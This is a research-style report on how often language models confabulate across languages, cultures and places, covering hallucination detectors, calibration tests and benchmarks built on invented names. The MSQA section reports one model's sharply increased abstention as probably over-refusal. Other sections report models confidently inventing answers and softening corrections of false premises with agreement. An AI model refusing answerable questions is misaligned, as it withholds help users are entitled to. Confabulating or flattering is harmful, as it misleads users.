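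The table gives a rough upper limit on the classifier's false alarms in Icelandic, if we assume that it wrongly marks the same share of good answers from every model. It marked 18% of Cogito-Qwen-32B's answers in total, so that share can hardly be above 18%. Even at 18%, false alarms alone cannot explain why it marked 60% of the smallest model's answers. If *x* is the share of those answers that are bad, and the classifier catches all of them, then *x* + 0.18 × (1 − *x*) = 0.60, so *x* is 51%. For the two largest models, however, almost all the marked answers could be false alarms. The limit would be looser if the smallest model wrote longer answers, since these have more tokens for the classifier to mark by mistake.

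In January 2026, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested directly how detectors cope with such languages. They translated simple factual questions, such as the capital of a given place, from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered them. The researchers then trained small classifiers to recognise wrong answers from the models' internal signals. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 50 is no better than a coin toss. These are approximate averages over the four models for questions about capitals, with a detector that reads the models' attention scores:

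| | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 77% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Detector trained in the same language | 80 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| Detector trained only in English | 80 | 54 | 56 | 52 |

Detectors trained on the language they are used for lose some quality, but much less than the models lose in accuracy. Detectors trained only on English are nearly useless in other languages. Both earlier studies trained their detectors on every language they measured, so they avoided this problem.

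This is only partly reassuring, because the score measures how well a detector ranks answers, while a confabulation rate depends on how many answers the detector flags. A detector can rank answers equally well in two languages and still wrongly flag far more of them in one. In the 30-language study, recall ranged from 33% in Hebrew to 89% in French, even though the detector had trained on both.

Other detectors also do worse in languages with less text. On one benchmark, *MultiHaluDet* (2026) scored 98.4 in English and 96.2 in French. It did worst in Amharic, out of four languages. *Halluverse-M³* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 language models classified planted errors, and all 14 did best in English and worst in Hindi. GPT-4o, which had also helped to plant the errors, scored 88.6% in English and 81.2% in Hindi on question answering. Weaknesses like these could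 change the ranking of languages with similar rates, or produce a gap of several points between two languages with the same true rate. They are too small to explain why the smallest model did so badly in Icelandic.

### Results that need no detector

For the first row of the table above, Datta and colleagues asked the same questions in every language and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, so the result does not depend on a detector. Asked for the capital of Irion County in Texas, the largest model correctly gave Mertzon in English and German. It answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali, so it had the fact but could not retrieve it in those two languages.

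About 10% of the translations in a sample were faulty, and outside English the matching rule agreed with human graders in a little over 88% of cases. Even if all those errors had counted against the models, they might explain only about 20 points of the 45 to 51 percentage point gaps between English and the three South Asian languages. The matching rule also counts abstentions as hallucinations, so the results measure how often models failed to answer correctly, not how often they invented something.

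Smaller gaps can nearly disappear when researchers fix errors of this kind. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro at first scored 97.6% in English, 90.4% in Bengali and 82.4% in French on a maths benchmark. After corrections to the translations and to how a program extracted the answers, the scores were 99.6%, 98.8% and 98.8%. Test errors had therefore produced almost all of the 15-point gap between English and French. The result does not carry over to questions about facts, because a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it.

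*FactNet* (2026) does separate wrong answers from refusals. On a sample of 2,000 facts, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 22.4% of questions in English, 35.7% in a second tier of languages and 44.1% in a third. Qwen-2.5-72B's figures were 27.8%, 39.2% and 48.3%. Both models refused fewer than 3% of the questions, so when they lacked a fact they nearly always stated something false. This is the clearest evidence here that models confabulate more often outside English, and don't just fail more often. However, the sample was divided by language tier, so the facts in the lower tiers may be more obscure.

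A study of conversations adds little to this. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, translated English small talk into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin and had six models reply. They conclude that hallucination is rare in Mandarin and much more common in Hindi and Farsi. But many of their examples of hallucination are irrelevant replies, such as an offer of help in response to a question about the ages of someone's children. The scores also don't consistently fit their conclusion. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5's replies agreed with the reference less in Mandarin (26.8) than in Hindi (55.1).

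### Newer models

Most of these results come from small or older models. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six commercial chatbots with web search, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). They asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi.

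The chatbots wrote and understood Hindi well, but their searches often missed the right source. Across all languages, more than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none, and for Hindi questions the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Web search can therefore reduce a model's reliance on its training data and still give speakers of some languages worse answers. Because the chatbots chose from five options, the test doesn't show whether they would have invented an answer or said they had found nothing.

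A model's tendency to abstain can also change between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. The card also reports that the quality of the model's output varies by language. If a new version abstains less in every language, false answers may increase most where its knowledge is weakest. Rates from the small open models of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to rates for current models.

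### What the questions were about

Together, these studies support the view that language affects models' accuracy, at least on short factual questions and reading tasks. The 30-language study is only weak evidence against this, because its rates depend heavily on the detector and it omits some of the languages that models handle worst.

These measurements show much less about culture than about language. For the 30-language study, ul Islam and colleagues accepted only articles of at least 2,000 characters that several people had edited and that carried no warning about missing sources. They aimed for about 1,000 articles per language but found only 519 in Sindhi and 186 in Hindi. A question in Sindhi might be about a Sindhi poet or the planet Saturn, and the published rates do not separate the two. Either way, the subject is well documented. The sample excludes any village festival that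 nobody has written about. It also excludes most facts that appear only once in the training data, which theory predicts models will get wrong.

A model could therefore have a low rate in Sindhi and still invent a great deal about Sindhi customs. The translated questions have the opposite limitation, since asking in Bengali about a county in Texas tests knowledge of America. Even the BBC questions, which come from local journalists, change the language and the region together. The one suggestive exception is the French questions, which came from the BBC's service for Africa. The chatbots did about as well on them as on the American questions in English. This suggests that the region a story comes from need not lower accuracy when the language is well supported and a major news organisation has covered the story. It doesn't show what happens when nobody has covered it. Separating the effects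 of language and region requires questions that people write about their own region and then ask in more than one language.

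## Measurements that vary the country or culture asked about

A model that knows less about a culture will give more false answers about it unless it also abstains more often. A test that compares cultures should therefore count abstentions as well as right answers, but few do. The best recent data come from *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of short factual questions that native speakers wrote about their own cultures.

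### Questions written by native speakers

MSQA has 1,064 questions in 11 languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Malay and Thai. The question writers used local sources such as dictionaries, official documents and folklore websites, and each question has one short answer. One question in Malay is about how many gong strokes end a funeral among the Murut Kolor, a people of Borneo, for a man and how many for a woman. Each of 21 models answered every question five times in the question's language. Gemini-3.1-Pro graded the answers against the reference answers, and its grades matched those of human annotators in 98% of 600 cases.

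The score for each language is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model never abstains, its score equals its accuracy. Averaged over the 21 models, the scores are between 51 and 54 for Portuguese, French, English and Spanish, 37 for Thai, 35 for Malay and 27 for Japanese.

Japanese has far more text online than Malay or Thai, so a shortage of text cannot explain why it comes last. Chen and colleagues point out that the Japanese questions are harder, with more on history and belief, while the Thai and Portuguese ones are easier. The differences between languages therefore reflect how hard the questions are as well as what the models know. The test leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish, and includes no language with very little text.

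Comparing models on the same questions avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. Doubao-2.0-Pro-H, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 55.7 on the Chinese questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 44.5. On the Thai questions, Doubao scored 30.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 58.5. Among small models, the French-oriented CroissantLLM got 13.1% of the French questions right, and the similarly sized, general-purpose Qwen3-1.7B got 3.6%. These differences are consistent with the idea that a model's knowledge of a culture depends on how much text from that culture it has seen, though the models also differ in other ways.

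To separate the effect of culture from that of language, Chen and colleagues also translated the questions into English. The score rose only from 21.1 to 25.5. If the errors had come mainly from misreading the original languages, translation should have helped much more. Most of these facts may have no English source, since a search found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

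### Wrong answers and abstentions

The table shows the combined results across all 11 languages for five of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the others, using the denominators introduced earlier.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempted | Wrong, as a share of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 30% | 92% |
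| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 44% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 41% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9% | 64.9% | 10.1% | 72% | 87% |

When GPT-5.5 lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 96% of the time, so it would invent more wherever it knew less. It scored 66.5 on the French questions and 45.4 on the Indonesian ones, so roughly a third of its French answers and more than half of its Indonesian answers must have been wrong. It need not have been more inclined to guess about Indonesia, since knowing fewer of the answers could account for the difference.

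Claude Opus 4.7 abstained more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. Its share of wrong answers fell by 12 percentage points, but its share of right answers also fell, by 9 points. Chen and colleagues do not report abstentions by language, but their scores put limits on the rates. Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese, 16.9 in Thai and 30.8 in Russian, down from 43.9, 51.0 and 59.0 for Opus 4.6. Given the overall totals, Opus 4.7 must have abstained on at least about 60% of the questions in those three languages combined, and on at most about 30% of the rest.

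Since Opus 4.6 could answer many of the same questions, much of this was probably over-refusal. Chinese is also one of the best-documented languages in the test. How often a model abstains depends on its training as well as its knowledge, so frequent abstention in a language does not reliably show that the model knows little about the culture.

Many of the wrong answers name something real. In 47.3% of them, the model gave the wrong custom, belief or symbol, often a better-known one from the same region. Such an answer is a confabulation under the broad definition, but the test does not measure how often models make up customs that nobody has ever practised. The answer key also has at least one error. One of the paper's examples of a model error is a question about when Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal, for which the key gives 1916 instead of 1815.

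### Measuring overconfidence

Users could discount unreliable answers if models stated low confidence in them. The usual measure of how well stated confidence matches accuracy is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and they then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

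ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about festivals. It states 95% confidence in 80 answers and gets 36 of them right (45%). It states 65% confidence in the other 20 and gets 10 right (50%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 50 and 15 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 15, or 43 points. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero.

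On MSQA, most models got only 20% to 50% of answers right when they stated more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error was 34.1 points for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, 39.1 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues call GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but only by comparison with the others.

Some of this comes from how the team chose the questions. Writers could try questions on commercial models before submitting them. The team also ran each question five times on three models, and reviewers could revise or replace any that the models usually got right. Selecting questions this way makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right on 90 of 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence, and the testers discard half of the questions it got right, it will be right on 45 of the remaining 55, or 82%. This effect is unlikely to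 explain accuracy as low as 20%, but it makes the size of the error hard to interpret.

The calibration figures are also inconsistent with the accuracy figures in the table. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Gemini-3.1-Pro got 67.9% of answers right, so its ECE would then be at most 32.1, even if its average confidence were 100%, but the reported figure is 39.1. Accuracy was probably lower in the calibration test, which used a different prompt.

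More importantly, MSQA has no comparison set of ordinary factual questions. It shows that models are overconfident about difficult local facts, but not whether they are more overconfident about those than about other facts.

### Translated and local questions in Marathi

A study from October 2026 does make that comparison. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 English trivia questions, on the same questions in Marathi, a language of western India, and on 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote from local news reports. The models estimated their chance of being right twice, once before answering and once after. These are the calibration errors in percentage points:

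| | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 19.5 | 20.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 19.4 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 7.1 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 7.7 | 12.2 | 25.5 |

Translation made little difference for GPT-5.4 and added about 5 points for Claude. The local questions added far more. Both models became less overconfident about the local questions once they were given their own answers, so they seem partly able to detect that those answers were weak.

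The local questions differ from the trivia in more than locality, as Kale acknowledges. One asks where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted the felling of trees, and another asks which city a regional politician was visiting in 2023. These facts are obscure, and a model might do just as badly on equally minor news from Ohio. Kale also had human graders score the local questions, with partial credit allowed, but scored the trivia by automatic matching. A fairer test would compare minor local news from Maharashtra with similar news from a well-documented region.

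Kale does not report how often the models abstained on the local questions, so the study shows misplaced confidence but gives no confabulation rate. In a separate analysis of 200 wrong answers from across the tests, confidence was highest for those that annotators had labelled as hallucinated, at 84% before answering and 76% after. This is partly circular, because an answer had to be stated confidently to count as hallucinated.

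### Deciding which questions to answer in African languages

A model can have low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 30% of its answers right and states 30% confidence in every one has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. To abstain on the questions it would get wrong, a model needs higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

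In November 2026, Grimbly's *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* measured this for English and 16 African languages. Most of the analysis uses seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered 500 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had translated from English into each African language. Confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option. The score is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 is again no better than a coin toss. The score was 82 in English and 60 in the African languages.

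Part of that gap could arise because the questions were harder for the models in the African languages, where accuracy was about half as high. Confidence separates right from wrong answers less well on hard questions in any language. Grimbly therefore rated the difficulty of each question by how often more than 5,000 other models had got the English version wrong, and used the ratings in two ways:

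- To match accuracy, Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, as many as it took for English accuracy to fall to the African level. The gap almost disappeared, because confidence in English was nearly useless on those questions too.
- To match difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by their English difficulty and compared the languages within each group. With a group's difficulty held constant, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the source of the difficulty ratings and the weighting of the groups.

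Even within those groups, accuracy was almost always lower in the African languages. Grimbly therefore concludes that the comparison cannot separate weaker confidence from questions that are harder for the model to answer in those languages.

Whatever the cause, the effect on users of these languages is large. Suppose a developer wants a model to make no more errors in an African language than it makes in English, and lets it decline the questions it is least confident about. Qwen2.5-32B got 18% of the English questions wrong. To keep its error rate that low in the African languages, it could answer only about 7% of questions. The figure for all seven models was 7.6%. It would have been 50.8% if the models had always been more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so poor confidence ranking and low accuracy each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%.

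Rescaling the models' confidence reduced the calibration error in the African languages from 43 points to about 5, but the share of questions they could safely answer did not change. Rescaling lowers all the confidence scores without changing their order, so it does not help identify which answers to withhold. Larger models did not close the gap with English either. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, where random guessing would score 25%.

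These results seem to conflict with Kale's finding that translation into Marathi made little difference, but Kale tested two much stronger commercial models, and most of Grimbly's languages have less text online than Marathi. The language of the question may matter much more when the model is weaker and the language has less text online. Neither study isolates the effect of culture, because the translated questions ask about the same things as the English originals. Grimbly's models had to choose an option every time, so the study measures how useful their confidence would be for deciding when to abstain, not whether they would abstain.

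### Comparisons between places

Another approach is to use a single language and ask the same question about different places. *WorldBench*, a 2024 test, did this with national statistics such as population and found that models were consistently less accurate about sub-Saharan Africa than about North America.

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, turned 100 requests for legal advice on Reddit into short scenarios with no trace of where they came from. In one, a landlord has still not returned a tenant's deposit after 45 days. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models in late 2024, to cite and summarise the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers then looked up each law. As a share of all 300 answers about each city, the results were:

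| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major error | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Model said no law applied | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The models made more errors about London and Sydney but were hardly more likely to say that no law applied. That answer is itself a claim, so it is not quite an abstention, but it was the obvious way to avoid citing a law. The models therefore seem to have filled the extra gaps in their knowledge with false statements. They made up a whole law in only 0.5% of answers. More often, they cited nonexistent sections or misdescribed real ones.

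None of the three cities is underrepresented by world standards, but error rates differed between Australian laws. Errors appeared in 39% of answers that cited the Fair Work Act, a national law, and in all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state law. Curran and colleagues suggest that laws covering fewer people appear less often in training data. The way a legal system is organised may also matter. Answers about Los Angeles drew on 37 different laws and those about London on 78, and California's large legal codes may be easier to cite.

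The evidence on city geography is much weaker than its authors suggest. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gave models 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each of several cities. They conclude that hallucination is worse in underrepresented places, citing lower scores for Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, in Bolivia. Here is the accuracy for those cities and three larger or richer ones, averaged over the seven models for which they give figures:

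| | New York | Beijing | London | Sucre | Kabul | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which places exist | 50% | 41% | 42% | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| How places are connected | 41% | 40% | 37% | 35% | 34% | 35% |
| All questions | 46% | 42% | 40% | 42% | 41% | 40% |

Only New York clearly stands out in the bottom row, and London has the lowest average. The models scored lower on the three less documented cities in questions about which places are near or connected to one another, where they did worse than random guessing. But on questions about which places exist, they did better on Kabul than on London or Beijing.

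The questions about existence come closest to testing invention. A typical one offers a real place, an invented one and "none of the other options", so a model can fail by accepting the invented place or by denying the real one. Wang and colleagues separate these two errors for Beijing, where denials were more common than they had expected, but not for the less documented cities. They also ran a version with a "cannot determine" option, which some models used far more than others, but again they did not compare cities. The lower scores on Cairo, Kabul and Sucre therefore do not show that models invented more about them.

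Models score about the same on Indian facts as on general ones, and which score is higher depends on the scoring method. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on both kinds of facts in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Averaged over subject areas, the models scored 41 out of 100 on general facts and 38 on Indian ones when the scoring allowed small differences in wording and answers in the wrong language. When it required an exact match, they scored 9 on general facts and 11 on Indian ones. Krutrim-2, a model trained mainly on Indian languages, did slightly better than larger general models on Indian facts and worse on general facts.

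The small gap is unsurprising because the questions about India come from the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles. The test covers well-documented subjects, such as India's constitution and its cricketers, but does not cover customs particular to one district. Terdalkar and colleagues also count any incorrect answer in the right language as a factual hallucination, with no separate category for "I don't know", so their figures combine missing knowledge with invention.

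### More refusals for poorer countries

One audit found the pattern a well-calibrated model should produce. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, for eight statistics about artificial intelligence in each of 213 countries and territories, such as the number of patents granted in 2025. Of the 1,704 replies, 44.0% stated that the model had no data and 11.4% gave a figure. Almost all the others discussed the subject in general terms or suggested where to look.

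Of the 30 places with the most refusals, 10 were in sub-Saharan Africa and 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Hung treats this as a failure to recognise the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). But for users worried about invention, "I have no data" is a much better reply than a made-up number. The audit is evidence that models don't always invent more when they know less about a place.

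It is not strong evidence, though. Each country had only eight questions, so a single reply changes its rate by 12.5 percentage points, and the model gave fewer than 200 figures in total. Angola is among both the 30 places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most figures. The places with the most refusals also include Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia.

Hung counts a reply as "factual" if it contains a number, and did not check whether the numbers were correct. But Meta released Llama-3 8B in April 2024, so its training data could not have included any country's results for 2025. The right response for Australia, as for Chad, was to abstain or to give a figure clearly labelled as a forecast. The places with the highest "knowledge rates", which include Australia, Spain and Saudi Arabia but also Laos and Madagascar, may be the ones where the model guessed most often.

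*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026), a later audit of four larger open models, classed between 61.2% and 85.1% of their answers as fabricated. Results varied more between models than between regions, and the regional figures again seem to run against expectation. About 44.5% of Mistral Large 3's answers on the Global South appear to have been accurate, compared with 29.7% of those on richer countries. This may be because many poorer countries score at or near zero on such measures, which a model can guess without knowing anything about the country.

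*To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B was more likely to write misinformation on request about countries with lower human development. But this measures how often the model complies with a harmful request, and a model can write a false story about a country whether or not it knows the truth.

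## Experiments with things that do not exist

Researchers need an answer key to check what a model says about an obscure custom, and for many customs nobody has written one. They can avoid this problem by asking about something they made up. As far as anyone can tell, there is no Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, so any date or venue a model gives for it is invented. The grader only has to decide whether the model supplied a detail or declined. But the researchers need to be sure that what they made up doesn't exist, which is hard for traditions that few people write about.

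### Making the names

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 names for things that do not exist by recombining real names and terms. They started with medical, scientific and legal terms and the names of events, places and creative works, many of them from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.

The researchers invented terms by joining parts of two words and using the result to replace a word in a real term. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They invented events by adding a rare word or phrase to a common pattern, such as "Battle for", which became "Battle for Wagner". The final set includes 920 festivals and 340 holidays, among them the Octave of Florian.

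They then searched for each of the 109,573 candidate names in Dolma, a largely English collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that had an exact match. They removed more names to avoid repeating the same patterns too often.

For each remaining name, they asked models whether it exists, what it is or means, when it happened or originated, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the model had abstained in each answer. The confabulation rate is the share of all questions on which the model did not abstain.

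### The effect of presupposing existence

Only the question about existence is neutral, and the other three presuppose it. These are the average rates for six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, calculated from the published results:

| | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All invented names | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |
| Festivals | 19.2% | 41.9% | 28.4% | 39.6% |
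| Holidays | 12.1% | 31.5% | 23.3% | 28.6% |

Asking what something is, instead of whether it exists, doubles the overall rate at which models treat nonexistent things as real. The gap is wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer commercial model, which Jung and Gonen tested on 1,060 of the terms. It accepted 6.3% of them when asked whether they exist, but explained 41.6% when asked what they mean. At least 35% of the terms must therefore be ones that it explained but did not accept as real when asked directly.

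This is a large effect for presupposition, the mildest form of pressure, but the questions also differ in what they ask for. Questions about dates presuppose existence too, and their rates are much lower. Gemma 3 12B had by far the highest rates, and without it the averages are nearly the same, at 11.1% for dates and 10.2% for existence. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower rate for dates (1.4%) than for existence (10.0%).

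Meanings may be easier to make up than dates. The invented term "levamisole dermatitis" combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a model can work out a reasonable meaning from the words, but not a date.

The low rate for existence questions may also partly reflect a habit of answering "no", which makes a model seem knowledgeable when it is asked whether an invented thing exists. *FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on 200 invented Persian idioms and proverbs, asking whether each was real and, separately, whether it was fake. One was "the sun won't stay behind the clouds", adapted from a real proverb about the moon. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the inventions under one wording and 3.5% under the other, though the paper's main text and appendix disagree about which wording was which.

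A cleaner test would ask for the same detail both ways, for example "Is there a Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, and if so, when is it?" and "When is the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival?" *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) comes closer by keeping a false statement fixed and changing what the user wants. In some prompts the user asks whether the statement is true, while in others a student asks for related search terms or a professor asks for academic papers. Most of the seven models challenged the statement less often when the user wanted search terms or papers. This supports the idea that models are less likely to correct a falsehood when the user takes it for granted, although the statements came from exam questions and were not about invented things.

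### Model size and reasoning

Larger models do not reliably invent less. When Jung and Gonen asked the Qwen 3 models about made-up events and other named things, the smallest model invented answers 31% of the time, the one with 14 billion parameters 10%, and the one with 32 billion 24%. When asked what made-up terms meant, Llama 3.1 8B invented answers 26% of the time and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B 51%. Newer models do not always invent less either. When asked about the made-up events, Gemini 3.5 Flash invented answers 19% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, 31%.

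In an earlier test, *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up species and medicines by recombining real names, and had language models invent businesses, events and products. They then asked 13 models about these as if they existed, with prompts such as "I'm looking for information on a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse." The results were similarly uneven. Averaged over the two groups, Llama 3.1 accepted 13% of the invented names as real in its 8-billion-parameter version, 24% at 70 billion and 7% at 405 billion. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the species and medicines but only 19% of the businesses, events and products. Because how much a model invents depends a good deal on the kind of thing it is asked about, it is risky to apply a rate for bacteria or medical terms to festivals.

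Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had some of the highest rates in Jung and Gonen's test. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 4% of terms when asked whether they exist but explained 55% when asked what they mean. At the medium setting, the rate for meanings was 41%, which suggests that longer reasoning helps, but the model often ran out of space before finishing. It completed 80% of its answers about the terms' meanings and only 25% of those about their origins at that setting. The rates include only completed answers, so they do not show how the model would have done on the rest.

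### Abstentions that still mislead

An answer can decline to describe an invented thing and still contain falsehoods. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstentions and found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them (17%). When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Jung and Gonen marked this as invented. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. The published rates do not count such falsehoods.

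Users may also miss a correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models challenged the false statement in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors, but 29.4% of all the answers mixed a challenge with praise or agreement. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most answers that contained a challenge were indirect in some way, with no plain statement that the user was wrong.

The researchers then showed answers to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading. English speakers rated the statements inaccurate 28.7% of the time after reading only indirect challenges, and 46.7% of the time after reading answers that plainly called them false. The German results were similar. Among Chinese speakers, only answers that combined agreement with an indirect challenge changed beliefs significantly, which the researchers had not expected.

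A model asked about an invented festival might reply, "This appears to be a lesser-known celebration, so you may want to consult local sources." A grader might well count this as an abstention because it gives no false date, but the user could easily believe afterward that the festival exists.

### Invented things as a substitute for rare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that invented names can stand in for real but rarely mentioned ones. If so, researchers could study how models handle subjects they know little about without needing the correct answers. To test this, they compared invented names with rare real ones, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, which had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.777 with those for rare names and at 0.306 with those for common names. Models also declined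 in similar ways for invented and rare names, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typo.

The correlation shows that a model that abstains more on invented names tends to abstain more on rare ones, but the two rates can still differ. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 80% and 70% of invented names and on 50%, 40% and 30% of rare ones. The correlation is perfect, but all three models attempt far more questions about the rare names. A gap in this direction is plausible because a model may have picked up enough fragments about a real festival from a few web pages to start an answer, while it has none about an invented festival. If so, tests with invented names would understate how often models attempt answers about little-known traditions. Those attempts can be right, so a difference in abstention rates is not necessarily a difference in confabulation rates.

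A model can also accept few inventions because it refuses too many questions in general. Bang and colleagues gave the same 13 models answerable questions from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted only 13% of the inventions, refused 83% of the answerable questions. Across all 13 models, the share of answerable questions refused correlates with the share of inventions rejected at about 0.70, calculated from the published figures. Much of what looks like recognising an invention may therefore be a general reluctance to answer. Training models to check every presupposition has a similar risk, since *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking makes models worse at ordinary questions.

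### Comparisons between places

Jung and Gonen asked all their questions in English and did not group the names by culture, so their results show that models invent a great deal about unfamiliar things and that presupposing questions can make them invent more, but not that either effect is larger for underrepresented cultures. Other researchers have used Southeast Asian languages to ask about invented things, or have attributed false social norms to real countries.

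Bang and colleagues made a limited comparison by place, setting their invented businesses in different cities and their invented events in different countries. They sorted these places into three groups by how often books mention them. Models accepted inventions most often for the middle group. (One sentence in the paper has "lowest", but the appendix and explanation both indicate the opposite.) The researchers suggest that models have enough information about famous places to detect that something is wrong, and can detect that they have little about obscure ones, but can't reliably detect how much they have about places in between.

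This fits the theoretical suggestion that confabulation might peak where a model has partial knowledge, and it counts against the claim that less text always means more invention. However, how often books mention a country is only a rough guide to how much a model has learned about its customs, and a model may be less likely to reject an invented harvest rite than an invented bookstore.

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) compares countries using 700 English questions with false premises about real people and things. The questions cover China, France, Germany, Iran, Italy, the UK and the US. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125 kg freestyle class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. That was Rio in 2016, where no Iranian won that class. The options are three real wrestlers and "I do not know", which is the correct choice.

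Averaged over six models, accuracy was 17% for the US and between 23% and 25% for the other six countries. Shafiei and colleagues suggest that Claude, the model that drafted the questions, wrote harder ones about the US because it had more information about the country. This is more likely than models confabulating most about the best-documented country. Random guessing would score 25%, so the averages are weak evidence of differences between the other countries. None of the seven countries is thinly documented by world standards. The wrong options are also usually real names, so the test measures whether models accept a false premise, not whether they make things up.

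### Proving that a custom does not exist

A name's absence from a web corpus is good evidence against a film festival, which needs publicity, but weak evidence against a village rite that people pass on by word of mouth. How much this matters depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a made-up name happens to match something real, and *c* the chance that the corpus would mention it if it were real. For a name with no match in the corpus, the chance that the thing exists anyway is

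*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

In a hypothetical example, 2% of odd names and 40% of ordinary-sounding ones match a real festival. The corpus mentions 95% of the festivals in a well-documented culture and 10% of those in a mainly oral one. These are the shares of supposedly invented festivals that are in fact real:

| | Well-documented culture | Mainly oral culture |
|---|---|---|
| Odd names | 0.1% | 1.8% |
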